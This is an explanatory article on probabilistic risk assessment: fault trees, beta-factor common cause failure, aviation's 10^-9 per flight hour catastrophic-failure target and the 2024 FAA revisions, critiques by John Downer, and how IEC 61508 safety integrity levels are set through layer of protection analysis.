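# Probabilistic risk assessment and IEC 61508 safety integrity levels: 10^-9 failure targets, independence assumptions and where they failed

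## How engineers calculate the chance of a rare failure

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate how often a system will cause harm. They list the sequences of events that could end in an accident, estimate the probability of each step, and combine the probabilities into one figure. The nuclear, aviation, space and chemical industries all use some form of PRA. Aviation's usual target for a catastrophic failure is one per billion flight hours, written 10^-9 per hour. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, has four grades of reliability. For equipment that works continuously, the strictest grade extends down to the same rate.

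### Why the figure comes from a calculation

If a device fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(-λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough that a device with rate λ would survive it only 5% of the time, which makes λT about 3. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the general rule: showing a rate below 10^-x per hour takes about 3 × 10^x failure-free hours at 95% confidence, and 4.6 × 10^x at 99%. For 10^-9 per hour at 95% confidence, that is about three billion hours, or 340,000 years on one device. Running a thousand copies continuously would reduce this to about 340 years, provided that the design and conditions of use stayed the same.

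In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing flight-control and similar software for such rare failures would take too long to be practical. If a system had exactly the permitted failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour mission, ten copies on test would run for an average of 114,155 years before the first one failed. With 10,000 copies, the average would still be 114 years.

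Engineers therefore measure how often individual parts fail, since those failures are common enough to count, and use the results to calculate the chance that the whole system fails. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces the first large-scale use of this approach to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The study's analysts broke a complex failure into smaller, observable events, assigned each a probability, and combined the probabilities through a logical structure. The calculation replaces centuries of testing with assumptions about how the parts interact, so the final figure can be badly wrong even when every measurement is right.

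### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

The most common logical structure is the fault tree, which Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced in 1962 to study the Minuteman missile. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) is still a standard reference. The analyst writes the unwanted outcome, the "top event", at the top of the page and works down through its causes to "basic events", such as the failure of a single part or a human error. Gates join the levels. The output of an OR gate occurs if any of its inputs occurs, while the output of an AND gate requires all of them.

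*Reliability and Safety Analysis* (Lundteigen, 2026) illustrates this with a fire-water system in which one engine drives two pumps that draw on the same water source. When heat bursts a sprinkler bulb, the pressure in the pipes drops, and a control loop (a pressure transmitter and a controller) opens a normally closed valve. The top event is that no water reaches the sprinklers during a fire. Under it is an OR gate, because a stuck valve, a failed transmitter, a failed controller or a stalled engine would each stop the water. The pumps are lower down, under an AND gate, because either pump can supply the water alone.

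A cut set is any combination of basic events that produces the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is necessary. "Valve stuck and transmitter dead" is a cut set but not minimal, because the stuck valve alone is enough. Lundteigen finds six minimal cut sets in this system. Five contain one event each: failure of the valve, the engine, the transmitter, the controller, or both pumps from a shared cause. The sixth contains two events, the independent failures of pump 1 and pump 2.

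This list is useful even before anyone adds numbers to it. It shows that the failure of any one of four parts can still stop the water, even though the designer included redundancy, meaning more parts than the task needs. The list also illustrates a weakness of the method, because it has no entry for an empty or blocked water source, which would disable both pumps. An analyst may have good reason to leave the source out of the study, but the calculation that follows gives any cause missing from the tree a probability of zero.

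### Adding and multiplying

In this example, which uses invented figures, the valve, the transmitter and the controller each fail on one demand in 10,000 (10^-4), and the engine and the pumps each fail on one in 2,000 (5 × 10^-4). The calculation leaves out shared causes for now.

Parts are in series when the system needs all of them, and their failure probabilities roughly add. For two independent events with probabilities a and b, the exact chance that at least one occurs is a + b − ab. With both at 10^-4, ab is 1/20,000 of the sum, so engineers drop it. Adding doesn't understate the risk even when the events are dependent, because the chance that at least one occurs never exceeds the sum of their probabilities.

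The chance that pumps 1 and 2 both fail is the chance that pump 1 fails times the chance that pump 2 fails *given that pump 1 has failed*. The analyst can use pump 2's ordinary failure probability for the second term only if the two failures are independent, meaning that one does not change the probability of the other. If each pump has a failure probability of 5 × 10^-4, independence gives 2.5 × 10^-7 for the pair. If every cause that stopped one pump also stopped the other, the probability of losing both would be 5 × 10^-4, which is 2,000 times higher, even though the data on individual pumps would be the same.

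With independent pumps, the whole system fails with a probability of about 8.0 × 10^-4. The valve and control loop contribute 3 × 10^-4, the engine contributes 5 × 10^-4, and the pumps contribute almost nothing, so a third pump would barely help. A second engine looks much more useful. If each pump has its own engine, the system has two separate channels, each with a failure probability of 5 × 10^-4 + 5 × 10^-4 = 10^-3. Multiplying these gives a probability of 10^-6 that both fail. On paper, the second engine makes the pumping part of the system 500 times less likely to fail.

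### The beta factor

That factor of 500 depends on the two channels having nothing in common, which is rarely true of two identical machines in one building. A common cause failure is the failure of two or more parts from one shared cause. The most widely used allowance for it is the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The analyst assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures strikes its partners as well, and that the remaining 1 − β are independent. If each channel fails with probability p, then

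P(both fail) ≈ [(1 − β)p]² + βp.

For p = 10^-3 and β = 5%, the first term is 9.0 × 10^-7 and the second is 5 × 10^-5. The total is 5.1 × 10^-5, about 50 times the 10^-6 calculated by assuming independence, and shared causes account for 98% of it. If one channel has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is about 1 in 20, compared with 1 in 1,000 under independence. The second engine therefore makes the pumping part about ten times more reliable, rather than 500 times.

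| β | Independent part | Shared part | Both channels fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^-6 | 0 | 1.0 × 10^-6 | 1 |
| 1% | 9.8 × 10^-7 | 1.0 × 10^-5 | 1.1 × 10^-5 | 11 times worse |
| 5% | 9.0 × 10^-7 | 5.0 × 10^-5 | 5.1 × 10^-5 | 51 times worse |
| 10% | 8.1 × 10^-7 | 1.0 × 10^-4 | 1.0 × 10^-4 | 101 times worse |

Once p is much smaller than β, the answer is close to βp. Duplication then improves reliability by a factor of at most 1/β, or 20 in this example, however good the individual channels are. A third identical channel would only move the result from 5.1 × 10^-5 to 5.0 × 10^-5. That is probably too gloomy: as Lundteigen points out, the basic model has every channel failing whenever a shared cause strikes, while a real cause may disable two channels out of three. (The full formulas also average over the time since the last test, which raises the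 independent term by a third and leaves the shared term alone.)

The result therefore depends mostly on β, which is hard to estimate. Lundteigen gives 1% to 10% as typical for dangerous failures that stay hidden until the next test. Common cause failures are rare, so handbooks combine limited field data with expert judgment. A 2009 draft of one Norwegian handbook put β at 10% for two pilot valves on the same main valve and 5% for pilot valves on different ones. The ordering makes sense, but the round numbers are probably rough estimates. IEC 61508 has a checklist of 37 questions for choosing β, but Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that nobody has explained the scores. A tenfold uncertainty in β makes the result uncertain by a factor of ten too, so the second significant figure in a result like 5.1 × 10^-5 means very little.

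### Random and systematic failure

These calculations assume that a part has a failure rate, which is reasonable for random hardware failures. Those come from wear or physical chance, such as corrosion or fatigue, and a large enough population of pumps will show a rate for them. A systematic failure comes from a fault in specification, design, software or procedure, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. In *Reliability of Safety Systems*, Rausand describes systematic failures as deterministically linked to their causes, so they can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures. Lundteigen gives the example of a smoke detector installed in the wrong place, which may never detect smoke even though it is in perfect working order.

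A worn bearing in a fire pump is a random failure, whereas a pump too small for the sprinklers it serves has a systematic fault and will fail in every large fire. Adding a backup pump built to the same specification doesn't protect against the systematic fault, because both pumps have it. For that fault β, the fraction of failures that disable both pumps, is effectively 100%.

Experts disagree about whether systematic failures belong in a probability calculation. A faulty program gives the same wrong output whenever it has the same input and internal state. But the inputs arrive unpredictably, so Butler and Finelli treat the resulting errors as a random process that has a rate, at least in principle. IEC 61508 classes software failures as systematic and applies its numerical targets only to random failures, a distinction that Ladkin declines to endorse. According to Lundteigen, manufacturers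 leave systematic faults out of their published failure rates because they cannot foresee how customers will install and use the product. Plant operators include them in their own rates because maintenance crews often repair a failed part without finding the cause. She expects systematic faults to be the largest contributor to failures in service. If she is right, a calculation that uses only manufacturers' rates omits most failures.

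### Where dependence comes from

Engineers distinguish the root cause of a common cause failure, which explains why a part failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why its partner failed too. In one of Lundteigen's examples, two pressure transmitters give false readings after a faulty calibration. The root cause is an error in the calibration procedure, and the coupling factor is the use of that procedure for both transmitters. Correcting the procedure prevents the failure, while using a different procedure for each transmitter would leave only one of them wrong, which redundancy can handle.

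The sources of dependence fall into six groups. In the fire-water system with two engines, they might look like this:

| Source of dependence | How both channels could fail |
|---|---|
| Shared location | A flood in the pump room stops both engines. |
| Shared supply | Both engines burn contaminated fuel from one tank. |
| Shared design | Both pumps have the same weak shaft seal. |
| Shared maintenance | One technician leaves both inlet valves closed after a service. |
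| Shared assumption | Designers sized both pumps for a smaller fire than the one that breaks out. |
| One failure causing another | The first engine breaks apart and a fragment cuts the second engine's fuel line. |

The last row is a cascading failure, which specialists usually distinguish from common cause failure because the first channel's failure causes the second's. The multiplication rule does not hold for either type.

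Analysts can include a source of dependence in the model in two ways. If they can name the cause and estimate its probability, they draw it in the fault tree as a separate event, like the single engine in the original fire-water system. Rausand and Lundteigen call this explicit modelling and suggest it for causes such as power failures, floods and human errors, where data exist. Analysts use the beta factor for the remaining causes, but it is a poor substitute for explicit modelling when the cause could have been named.

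Diversity, meaning the use of different technologies for the same job, weakens some of these links. Lundteigen compares two ways of adding a second protection against excess pressure in a vessel. A second electronic system would probably have the same type of transmitter, controller and valve as the first, and the same staff would test it with the same procedures. A mechanical relief valve works on another principle and avoids most of these shared weaknesses. But both protections still depend on the engineers' estimate of the highest possible flow, and both may be too small if that estimate is too low.

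Rausand counts a layer of protection as independent only if someone can demonstrate that it has no potential for common cause failure with any other layer. Few pairs of safeguards on one site would meet that standard if it were taken literally. Testing cannot settle whether safeguards are independent either. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail at a rate of 10^-5 per hour, which would fail together at a rate of around 10^-10 per hour if they were independent. If the true joint rate were 10^-7, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers might well conclude that the programs were independent. Engineers are left to argue for independence from separate rooms, power and wiring. Butler and Finelli accept that argument for physical faults in isolated hardware but not for design mistakes.

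### Event trees and the choice of units

A fault tree traces an outcome back to its causes. An event tree starts with an initiating event, such as a fire, and branches on whether each safeguard succeeds or fails. Analysts often use the two together, with a fault tree supplying the probability at each branch.

Suppose the building has one serious fire every ten years. The improved fire-water system fails with a probability of about 3.5 × 10^-4 (3 × 10^-4 from the valve and control loop and 5.1 × 10^-5 from the two channels). If the fire brigade then fails to contain the fire one time in ten, the building burns down with a frequency of 0.1 × 3.5 × 10^-4 × 0.1, or 3.5 × 10^-6 per year, which is about once in 285,000 years. The probability at each branch must account for what happened at the earlier branches. If the sprinklers failed because the water source was dry, and the brigade's hoses draw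 on the same source, the last factor is close to 1 rather than 0.1.

This calculation multiplies a frequency per year by probabilities per demand to give another frequency per year. Industries state their targets in different units, and comparing the numbers without their units is a common mistake. For a safety function that is rarely called on, such as a sprinkler system, the natural measure is the average probability that it fails when called on, or PFD. For one that acts often or continuously, such as flight control, it is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour, or PFH. Nuclear analysts state core damage frequency, the estimated frequency of severe damage to a reactor's fuel, per reactor-year. For functions that wait for a demand, Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the frequency of the hazardous event as the frequency of demands times the PFD. With a PFD of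 5 × 10^-3 and one demand a year, the hazardous event will occur about once in 200 years.

*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* cites two targets that can't be compared directly because their units differ. The software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England had to achieve a failure probability of 10^-3 per demand, while a flight-control system might have to achieve 10^-9 per hour, a number a million times smaller. If the reactor needs its protection system once a year, the system will fail when needed about 10^-3 times a year. A flight-control system that works 3,000 hours a year will fail about 3 × 10^-6 times a year, which is only about 330 times less often. If the reactor needs protection only once in a thousand years, its figure falls to 10^-6 per year, lower than the flight-control system's. Aviation targets of 10^-9 also need a stated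 unit. Butler and Finelli used 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission, which is equivalent to 10^-10 per hour and so ten times stricter than 10^-9 per hour.

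## The aviation rule of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

The 10^-9 figure comes from the certification of airliners. In the United States, 14 CFR 25.1309, a federal regulation that applies to nearly all the equipment on a large aircraft, requires every catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". The current advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *System Design and Analysis* (2024), interprets that phrase as a probability on the order of 10^-9 per flight hour or less. The circular is guidance, so the number does not have the force of law.

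A failure condition is a state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, and many combinations of failed parts may lead to it. It would be the top event in a fault tree. The 10^-9 limit applies to each catastrophic condition separately, so the limit for the whole aircraft is looser, and the limit for a single part may be looser still.

### From the accident record to 10^-9

British regulators worked out the number for Concorde, starting in the 1960s. The FAA gives their reasoning in an appendix:

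1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, a rate of 10^-6 per hour.
2. Roughly 10% of them came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. Severe accidents of this kind should therefore be rarer than 10^-7 per hour.
3. An aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions. Sharing 10^-7 equally among them gives each one 10^-9.

The Concorde standard originally limited only the total probability of catastrophic failure, to 10^-7 per hour. During certification the regulators found it impractical to analyse every hazard and add up the results, so they assumed 100 catastrophic conditions and limited each to 10^-9. Adding the probabilities is valid even if the conditions are related, but the inputs are rough. If an aircraft had 500 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, the total would be 5 × 10^-7 per hour, half the 1960s rate for severe accidents of every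 kind.

Suppose a manufacturer builds 1,000 aircraft of one type and each flies 75,000 hours, for a total of 75 million hours. A condition with a rate of 10^-9 per hour then has about a 7% chance of occurring in the fleet. This fits the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable", a condition not expected to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of the type. A hundred such conditions would together cause seven or eight accidents on average, which helps explain why the FAA denies that its figures are goals or expectations for the accident rate.

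### Severity classes and averages

The permitted probability falls as the consequences get worse. The FAA has five classes:

| Severity | Typical effect | Verbal limit | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew | Probable | 10^-3 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 10^-5 |
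| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be reliable, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | Extremely remote | 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10^-9 |

These limits are approximate. Data on component failures are rarely precise, so the FAA accepts results "on the order of" the limit, which for the two strictest classes can mean up to three times higher. The first circular with such figures, the FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982), described them as goals. A calculated 10^-9 is also not enough for the FAA if experience indicates that a catastrophic failure can happen.

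Each figure is an average over the life of the fleet. Analysts normally calculate the chance that the condition arises on a flight of average length, then divide by the length in hours. This could understate the risk of a failure that matters only during landing. If its probability is 5 × 10^-9 per landing and the average flight lasts ten hours, division gives 5 × 10^-10 per hour, which meets the 10^-9 limit. For such failures, the FAA has the analyst divide by one hour instead, which gives 5 × 10^-9 and exceeds the limit.

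### No single failure may be catastrophic

Manufacturers must also ensure that no single failure, however improbable, can result in a catastrophic condition. Designers have to assume that any one part or connection may fail on any flight. A valve with a calculated failure rate of 10^-12 per hour would easily meet the numerical limit, but the design would still be unacceptable if the valve's failure alone could bring down the aircraft.

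The FAA also counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so the manufacturer cannot multiply their probabilities without that evidence. For example, losing two hydraulic systems would count as a single failure if their pipes ran side by side and one burst tyre could cut both.

If two channels each fail with a probability of 3 × 10^-5 per flight hour and are independent, the probability that both fail is 9 × 10^-10, just inside the limit. With a beta factor of 1%, the low end of Lundteigen's typical range, that probability rises to 3 × 10^-7, about 300 times too high. For shared causes alone to stay within 10^-9, β would have to be below about 1 in 30,000. Nobody could measure a fraction that small, so the case for 10^-9 depends mainly on engineering arguments that the channels have nothing in common.

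The FAA recommends three studies to support those arguments, known together as common cause analysis. Zonal safety analysis examines the equipment installed close together in each area of the aircraft, including how the effects of a leak, a chafed cable or a maintenance mistake could spread from one item to another. Particular risk analysis traces everything that could be damaged by an event outside the systems concerned, such as a fire, a bird strike, lightning or a burst tyre. (Aviation engineers also abbreviate this to PRA, but it is unrelated to probabilistic risk assessment.) Common mode analysis checks whether the events whose probabilities the analyst multiplied in the fault tree really are independent. It covers errors in specification, design, manufacture, installation and maintenance, which two widely separated channels can easily share.

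The single-failure rule has exceptions. A manufacturer may disregard a failure if any experienced person would agree that it would not happen, but may not use a probability calculation to justify doing so. Separate regulations cover some dangerous failures, including jammed flight controls and engine rotors that burst through their casing, as one did on United 232.

### Software and crew errors have no failure rate

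Design errors in software cause systematic failures. Inspection and exhaustive testing can find such errors in simple equipment. The FAA accepts that this may be impossible for complex, integrated systems, because nobody can list all the states they might enter. Its alternative is development assurance, a planned programme of work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The worse the possible consequences, the more rigorous the work must be.

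The industry's software standard, DO-178, has five levels of rigour, based on the effect a software failure could have: catastrophic for level A, hazardous for B, major for C, minor for D and no effect on safety for E. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program. At level B they must also take every branch in both directions, and at level A they must show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the outcome.

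Level A describes how carefully people developed the program and doesn't give a probability of failure. Nobody has shown that such software fails less than once in a billion hours. A fault tree can therefore include a precise probability that the hardware in two computers will fail together, but not that the same programming error will affect both. The 10^-9 in a certification document usually covers only the hardware failures.

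The analysis does not assign a probability to human error either, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate one for mistakes by pilots or maintenance crews. If specialists judge that pilots will recognise a warning and that the response will not overload them, the analysis may treat the response as successful, which in effect sets the probability of pilot error to zero. Simulator sessions and flight tests can check this judgement, but it remains an assumption, and such an assumption failed in the 737 MAX accidents.

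### What changed in 2024

The FAA revised section 25.1309 in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule that took effect on 26 September 2024. A new circular, AC 25.1309-1B, replaced one from 1988. Both bring US requirements closer to those of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which American manufacturers already had to meet, so the FAA expected the cost to be minimal. The rule formally separates hazardous failure conditions from major ones, as the industry already did in practice. It also restores the explicit ban on catastrophic single failures, which the FAA had removed from the text by mistake in 1970 and manufacturers had continued to follow.

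The largest change concerns latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen. If a backup fails this way, the aircraft may fly for months one failure away from an accident. Averaging hides this risk because it combines the few flights made with a failed backup and the many made with a working one.

A worked example in the FAA circular shows how the risk on some flights can far exceed the average. A hidden failure has a rate of 4 × 10^-6 per hour and may go undetected for 1,000 hours, so the probability that it is present can reach 4 × 10^-3. The second failure needed for a catastrophe has a rate of 10^-7 per hour, or 2.5 × 10^-7 over a flight of two and a half hours. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 10^-9 per flight, or 4 × 10^-10 per hour, which is less than half the limit of 10^-9 per hour. But on a flight where the hidden failure is already present, the risk is 10^-7 per hour,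 250 times the average.

Under the new rule this design fails. When two failures can cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show three things in addition to the overall 10^-9:

- Adding further protection would be impractical.
- Once the hidden failure has occurred, the remaining risk is no more than about 10^-5 per flight hour.
- The probability of the hidden failure is no more than 1 in 1,000.

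The example breaks the last condition because 4 × 10^-3 is four times the limit of 10^-3. Checking the part every 250 hours instead of every 1,000 would reduce the probability to the limit. A design cannot be at both new limits, because 10^-5 times 10^-3 is 10^-8, ten times the 10^-9 target. If the remaining risk is 10^-5 per hour, the probability of the hidden failure must be 10^-4 or less.

Where practical, manufacturers must eliminate other hidden failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. Otherwise, they must keep the time those failures stay hidden as short as possible. The FAA had proposed a limit of 1 in 1,000 for these failures as well. The avionics company Garmin objected that the limit would apply even where it would take three or four more failures to cause anything serious. The FAA moved the limit into the circular as one acceptable method, and exempted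 systems that would still meet their targets if the hidden failure had already occurred.

Accidents prompted some of these changes. Lauda Air Flight 004 crashed in 1991 (the FAA's text gives 1994) after a hidden failure and an active one combined in a thrust reverser, which redirects engine thrust to slow an aircraft after landing. Regulators then required a third lock, so that three failures would have to coincide instead of two. Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board, when a badly lubricated jackscrew in the tail wore out and failed. Manufacturers must now list as mandatory limitations the maintenance checks that their safety case depends on. This makes the checks harder to skip, but the calculation still assumes mechanics will do them properly.

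### Downer's argument and the regulators' case

John Downer, who studies technological risk at the University of Bristol, doubts that anyone can establish such figures in advance. He argues in *Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2024) that even rigorous assessments can contain undetectable errors, because every test and model simplifies the world. Engineers must judge which differences between the laboratory and real flight matter, and some of those judgements will be wrong.

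When the limit is 10^-9 per hour, even a small chance that the analysis missed something can push the expected failure rate above it. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysts overlooked a cause of catastrophe that has a rate of 10^-5 per hour. That possibility alone adds 10^-8 per hour to the expected rate, ten times the limit. To justify 10^-9, the manufacturer would have to be far more certain that the analysis is complete than people usually can be about a complicated machine.

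Redundancy doesn't remove the difficulty, because the calculation then depends on the backups failing independently. Downer (2009) argues in *When Failure is an Option* that regulators' idea of redundancy contains ambiguities that make their predictions imperfect. Counting backups can be badly misleading. On 24 June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash near Java and all four engines stopped, though the crew managed to restart them. The ash affected every engine, so the probability of four unrelated failures was almost irrelevant.

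Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a disaster*, goes further and disputes that every failure implies an error that someone could have foreseen. He uses the fuselage failure of Aloha Airlines Flight 243 in 1988 to propose a category of accidents that come from the limits of engineering knowledge. This is harder to accept as a general rule, because accident investigators often find a warning that someone could have acted on, and greasing Flight 261's jackscrew would have prevented its failure. But his argument against the calculations needs only a few accidents to be unforeseeable, since those would be enough to invalidate a claim of 10^-9.

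Airliners seem to be about as reliable as the calculations predict, which poses a difficulty for Downer. He accepts that they are. Even in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, which discusses the door plug that blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet, he calls failures in modern jetliners "extremely uncommon". He attributes this reliability to experience. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so a new airliner has much in common with earlier ones that have flown for many millions of hours. When one crashes, investigators find out which assumption was wrong, and engineers correct it in later aircraft. The calculation comes out about right because the industry has already discovered, often through fatal crashes, most of what would have made it wrong.

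The regulators' case is less opposed to this than it first appears. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because it believes service experience has shown the resulting level of safety to be acceptable. It credits fail-safe design and the combined use of qualitative and quantitative guidance, and it insists that numbers should support engineering judgement without replacing it. For simple, conventional equipment, a manufacturer can sometimes avoid the calculation by citing a good record on similar aircraft. This reliance on service records is close to Downer's account of where the industry's knowledge comes from.

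The service record can settle only part of the disagreement. Suppose the fleet of 1,000 aircraft completed its 75 million hours without a catastrophic system failure. By Ladkin's rule, this would show with 95% confidence that the total rate was below 4 × 10^-8 per hour, which is good evidence that the type met the overall target of 10^-7. But that bound is 40 times too high to confirm 10^-9 for any particular condition. The record also wouldn't show whether the safety came from careful calculation or long experience, since we would expect few crashes in a mature design either way.

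New technology would be a better test. If Downer is right, calculations should be least reliable for the designs that differ most from earlier ones, and other industries cannot be as confident as aviation in their results just because they use its methods. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) argues that we cannot know the reliability of nuclear reactors in the way we know that of jetliners. The FAA also treats novelty as a reason for caution. It says manufacturers who cannot validate a critical assumption should build extra margin into the design or the analysis, or show that the conclusion would hold even if the assumption were somewhat wrong. They may later use data from service to relax precautions such as frequent inspections.

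## How IEC 61508 sets safety integrity levels and divides them among parts

Until the 1980s, the systems that shut down dangerous equipment used electromechanical relays, which engineers could check by following the wiring. When programmable controllers became available, many engineers doubted that they were safe enough to replace relays. According to Lundteigen, they objected that software faults could stay hidden until unusual conditions triggered them, that programs were easy to change, and that there was no accepted method for developing safety-critical software. But controllers could also test themselves, report faults and manage plants too complex for relays. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) worked with industry on rules for using them safely, and published IEC 61508 in 1998 and a second edition in 2010.

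Parts 1 to 4 of IEC 61508 contain the requirements, and Parts 5 to 7 give guidance. Committees have adapted the standard for particular industries, for example as IEC 61511 for process plants and ISO 26262 for cars. Manufacturers of transmitters, controllers and valves often hire a certification company, such as TÜV or Exida, to confirm that a product complies.

IEC 61508 assigns safety integrity levels (SILs) to safety functions, which are actions that bring equipment to a safe state, such as closing a valve at high pressure. A function's SIL specifies how reliable it must be. A transmitter advertised as "SIL 3" is only one part of a function. Its certificate means that it is suitable for a SIL 3 function, but the function as a whole may still fall short of that level.

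### The four levels

| SIL | Functions needed less than once a year: average probability of failure on demand (PFD) | Functions needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour (PFH) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |
| 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |

The PFD and PFH scales agree at about one demand a year. If a function with a PFD of 10^-5 faces one demand a year, it will fail when needed about 10^-5 times a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so this is 1.1 × 10^-9 failures per hour, close to the lower end of the SIL 4 range for PFH.

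The ranges stop at 10^-5 and 10^-9 because the committee didn't expect complex electronics to do better. In a note to the draft third edition of Part 2, IEC (2025) describes the limits as what relatively complex systems can achieve "at the present time", and accepts that simpler systems may do better. The limits are a judgement about technology, and the note includes no calculation to support them. According to Lundteigen, engineers who find they need a PFD below 10^-5 assume they cannot achieve it and redesign the process instead. Some industries also rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, but railway signalling often uses it because railways have few other systems that could help reduce the risk.

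The aviation target of 10^-9 is an upper limit, whereas in IEC 61508 10^-9 is the lowest failure rate in the table, and a function that fails almost ten times as often still qualifies for SIL 4. The aviation limit applies to a catastrophic condition of the aircraft, while a PFH covers the dangerous failures of a single safety function, which may do no harm if another protection works. The aviation figure came from dividing up an accident rate, but the lower limit of SIL 4 came from an opinion about what engineers can build.

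### From a tolerable accident rate to a SIL

IEC 61508 does not prescribe a SIL for any particular function, or a method for choosing one. The plant's owner must decide how often an accident would be tolerable, sometimes within a regulator's limits. Lundteigen reports that the offshore oil and gas industry often accepts the loss of a main safety feature, such as the escape routes or the control room, no more than once in 10,000 years. For a single hazardous event that could lead to such a loss, the limit is typically the same or ten times stricter.

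Many process companies derive a SIL from that limit using layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which the US Center for Chemical Process Safety developed. Specialists first hold a workshop to identify what could go wrong in each section of the plant. For each serious outcome, they list the causes and estimate the frequency of each, often from their company's standard values. They then multiply that frequency by the probability that each layer of protection fails.

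In Lundteigen's example, excess pressure could burst a tank that separates gas from liquid. The company will tolerate one such burst in 10,000 years. The tank has an ordinary control system, an electronic safety function that closes the inlet valve, and a mechanical relief valve. The table below uses invented causes and probabilities, chosen to give the same totals as hers.

| | Control system wrongly closes the outlet | Heater fault raises the pressure |
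|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the cause | 0.2 per year | 0.1 per year |
| Control system fails to correct it | 1 | 0.1 |
| Inlet valve fails to close | 0.01 | 1 |
| Relief valve fails to open | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Tank overpressure** | **2 × 10^-4 per year** | **1 × 10^-3 per year** |
| New safety function fails | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Overpressure with the new function** | **1 × 10^-5 per year** | **5 × 10^-5 per year** |

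A value of 1 means the layer gets no credit. The control system can't correct a problem it is causing, and closing the inlet doesn't stop a heater from raising the pressure of what is already in the tank.

With the existing layers, the two causes together lead to 1.2 × 10^-3 overpressures per year, or one in 833 years, which is 12 times too often. The company therefore adds a function that opens valves to the flare, where the plant burns off unwanted gas. The function's PFD must be at most 1/12, or 0.083. Lundteigen gives it 0.05, which falls in the SIL 1 range and lowers the total to 6 × 10^-5 per year, or one overpressure in 16,667 years.

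The required SIL therefore depends on how much risk reduction is credited to the other layers. In another of Lundteigen's examples, the pressure in a tank exceeds its design limit once in five years and the company will tolerate this once in 10,000 years, so the protection must reduce the frequency by a factor of 2,000. A single safety function would need a PFD of 5 × 10^-4, which is SIL 3. If the workshop also counts a separate protection that fails one time in 20, a PFD of 10^-2 is enough, and she assigns SIL 2. A lower SIL usually means cheaper equipment and less paperwork, so a company has a financial reason to count another layer as independent.

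### What counts as an independent layer

Rausand defines independence strictly, ruling out any potential for common cause failure between layers, and gives three further conditions. A layer must be specifically intended to prevent or limit one hazardous event, which may have several causes. Its designers must have dealt with both random and systematic failures, and staff must be able to check regularly that it still works.

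The ordinary control system can be credited with reducing risk by at most a factor of ten, even if its record suggests that it does better. That corresponds to a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, the upper boundary of SIL 1. Lundteigen justifies the cap on the grounds that nobody can argue that a control system is more reliable than the least reliable safety function. Without the cap, a company could claim the benefits of a safety function for equipment that had not met the requirements for one.

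The cap limits the credit for one layer, but the remaining layers may still share a weakness. In the tank example, the relief valve and the new safety function both release gas into the flare system. Suppose that a blocked flare pipe would disable both on one demand in 100, and that their individual failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.05 already include this. The probability that both fail is then about 0.0136, instead of the 0.005 calculated by assuming independent failures. Overpressure would occur about once in 6,100 years, more often than the company will tolerate.

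A LOPA table has no entry for a pipe that two protection layers share, so someone in the workshop has to notice the shared pipe and either credit the layers with less risk reduction or change the design.

### Three requirements for a finished design

Once a function has a SIL, its design must meet a limit on the calculated probability of failure, a minimum level of redundancy and a requirement for protection against systematic failure. The weakest of the three results determines the SIL it achieves. A function with a PFD as low as 10^-4 may qualify only for SIL 1 because its sensor has no backup or its software came from a poorly controlled project.

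The probability calculation combines the failure rates of the parts, their test intervals and a beta factor for shared causes of failure into a PFD or PFH for the whole function. The result must fall within or below the range for the required SIL.

### Minimum redundancy

The redundancy requirement exists partly because engineers don't fully trust these calculations. If a manufacturer supplies failure rates that are too low, a single cheap transmitter may appear good enough for SIL 3. Lundteigen compares the requirement to "brake pads" because it limits how far designers can simplify a system based on an optimistic PFD.

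The standard measures redundancy by hardware fault tolerance, the number of dangerous faults that a subsystem can have and still work. Sensors, logic and actuators are separate subsystems. A single transmitter has a fault tolerance of zero. If any one of three transmitters can trigger a shutdown, the tolerance is two. If two of the three must agree, it is one.

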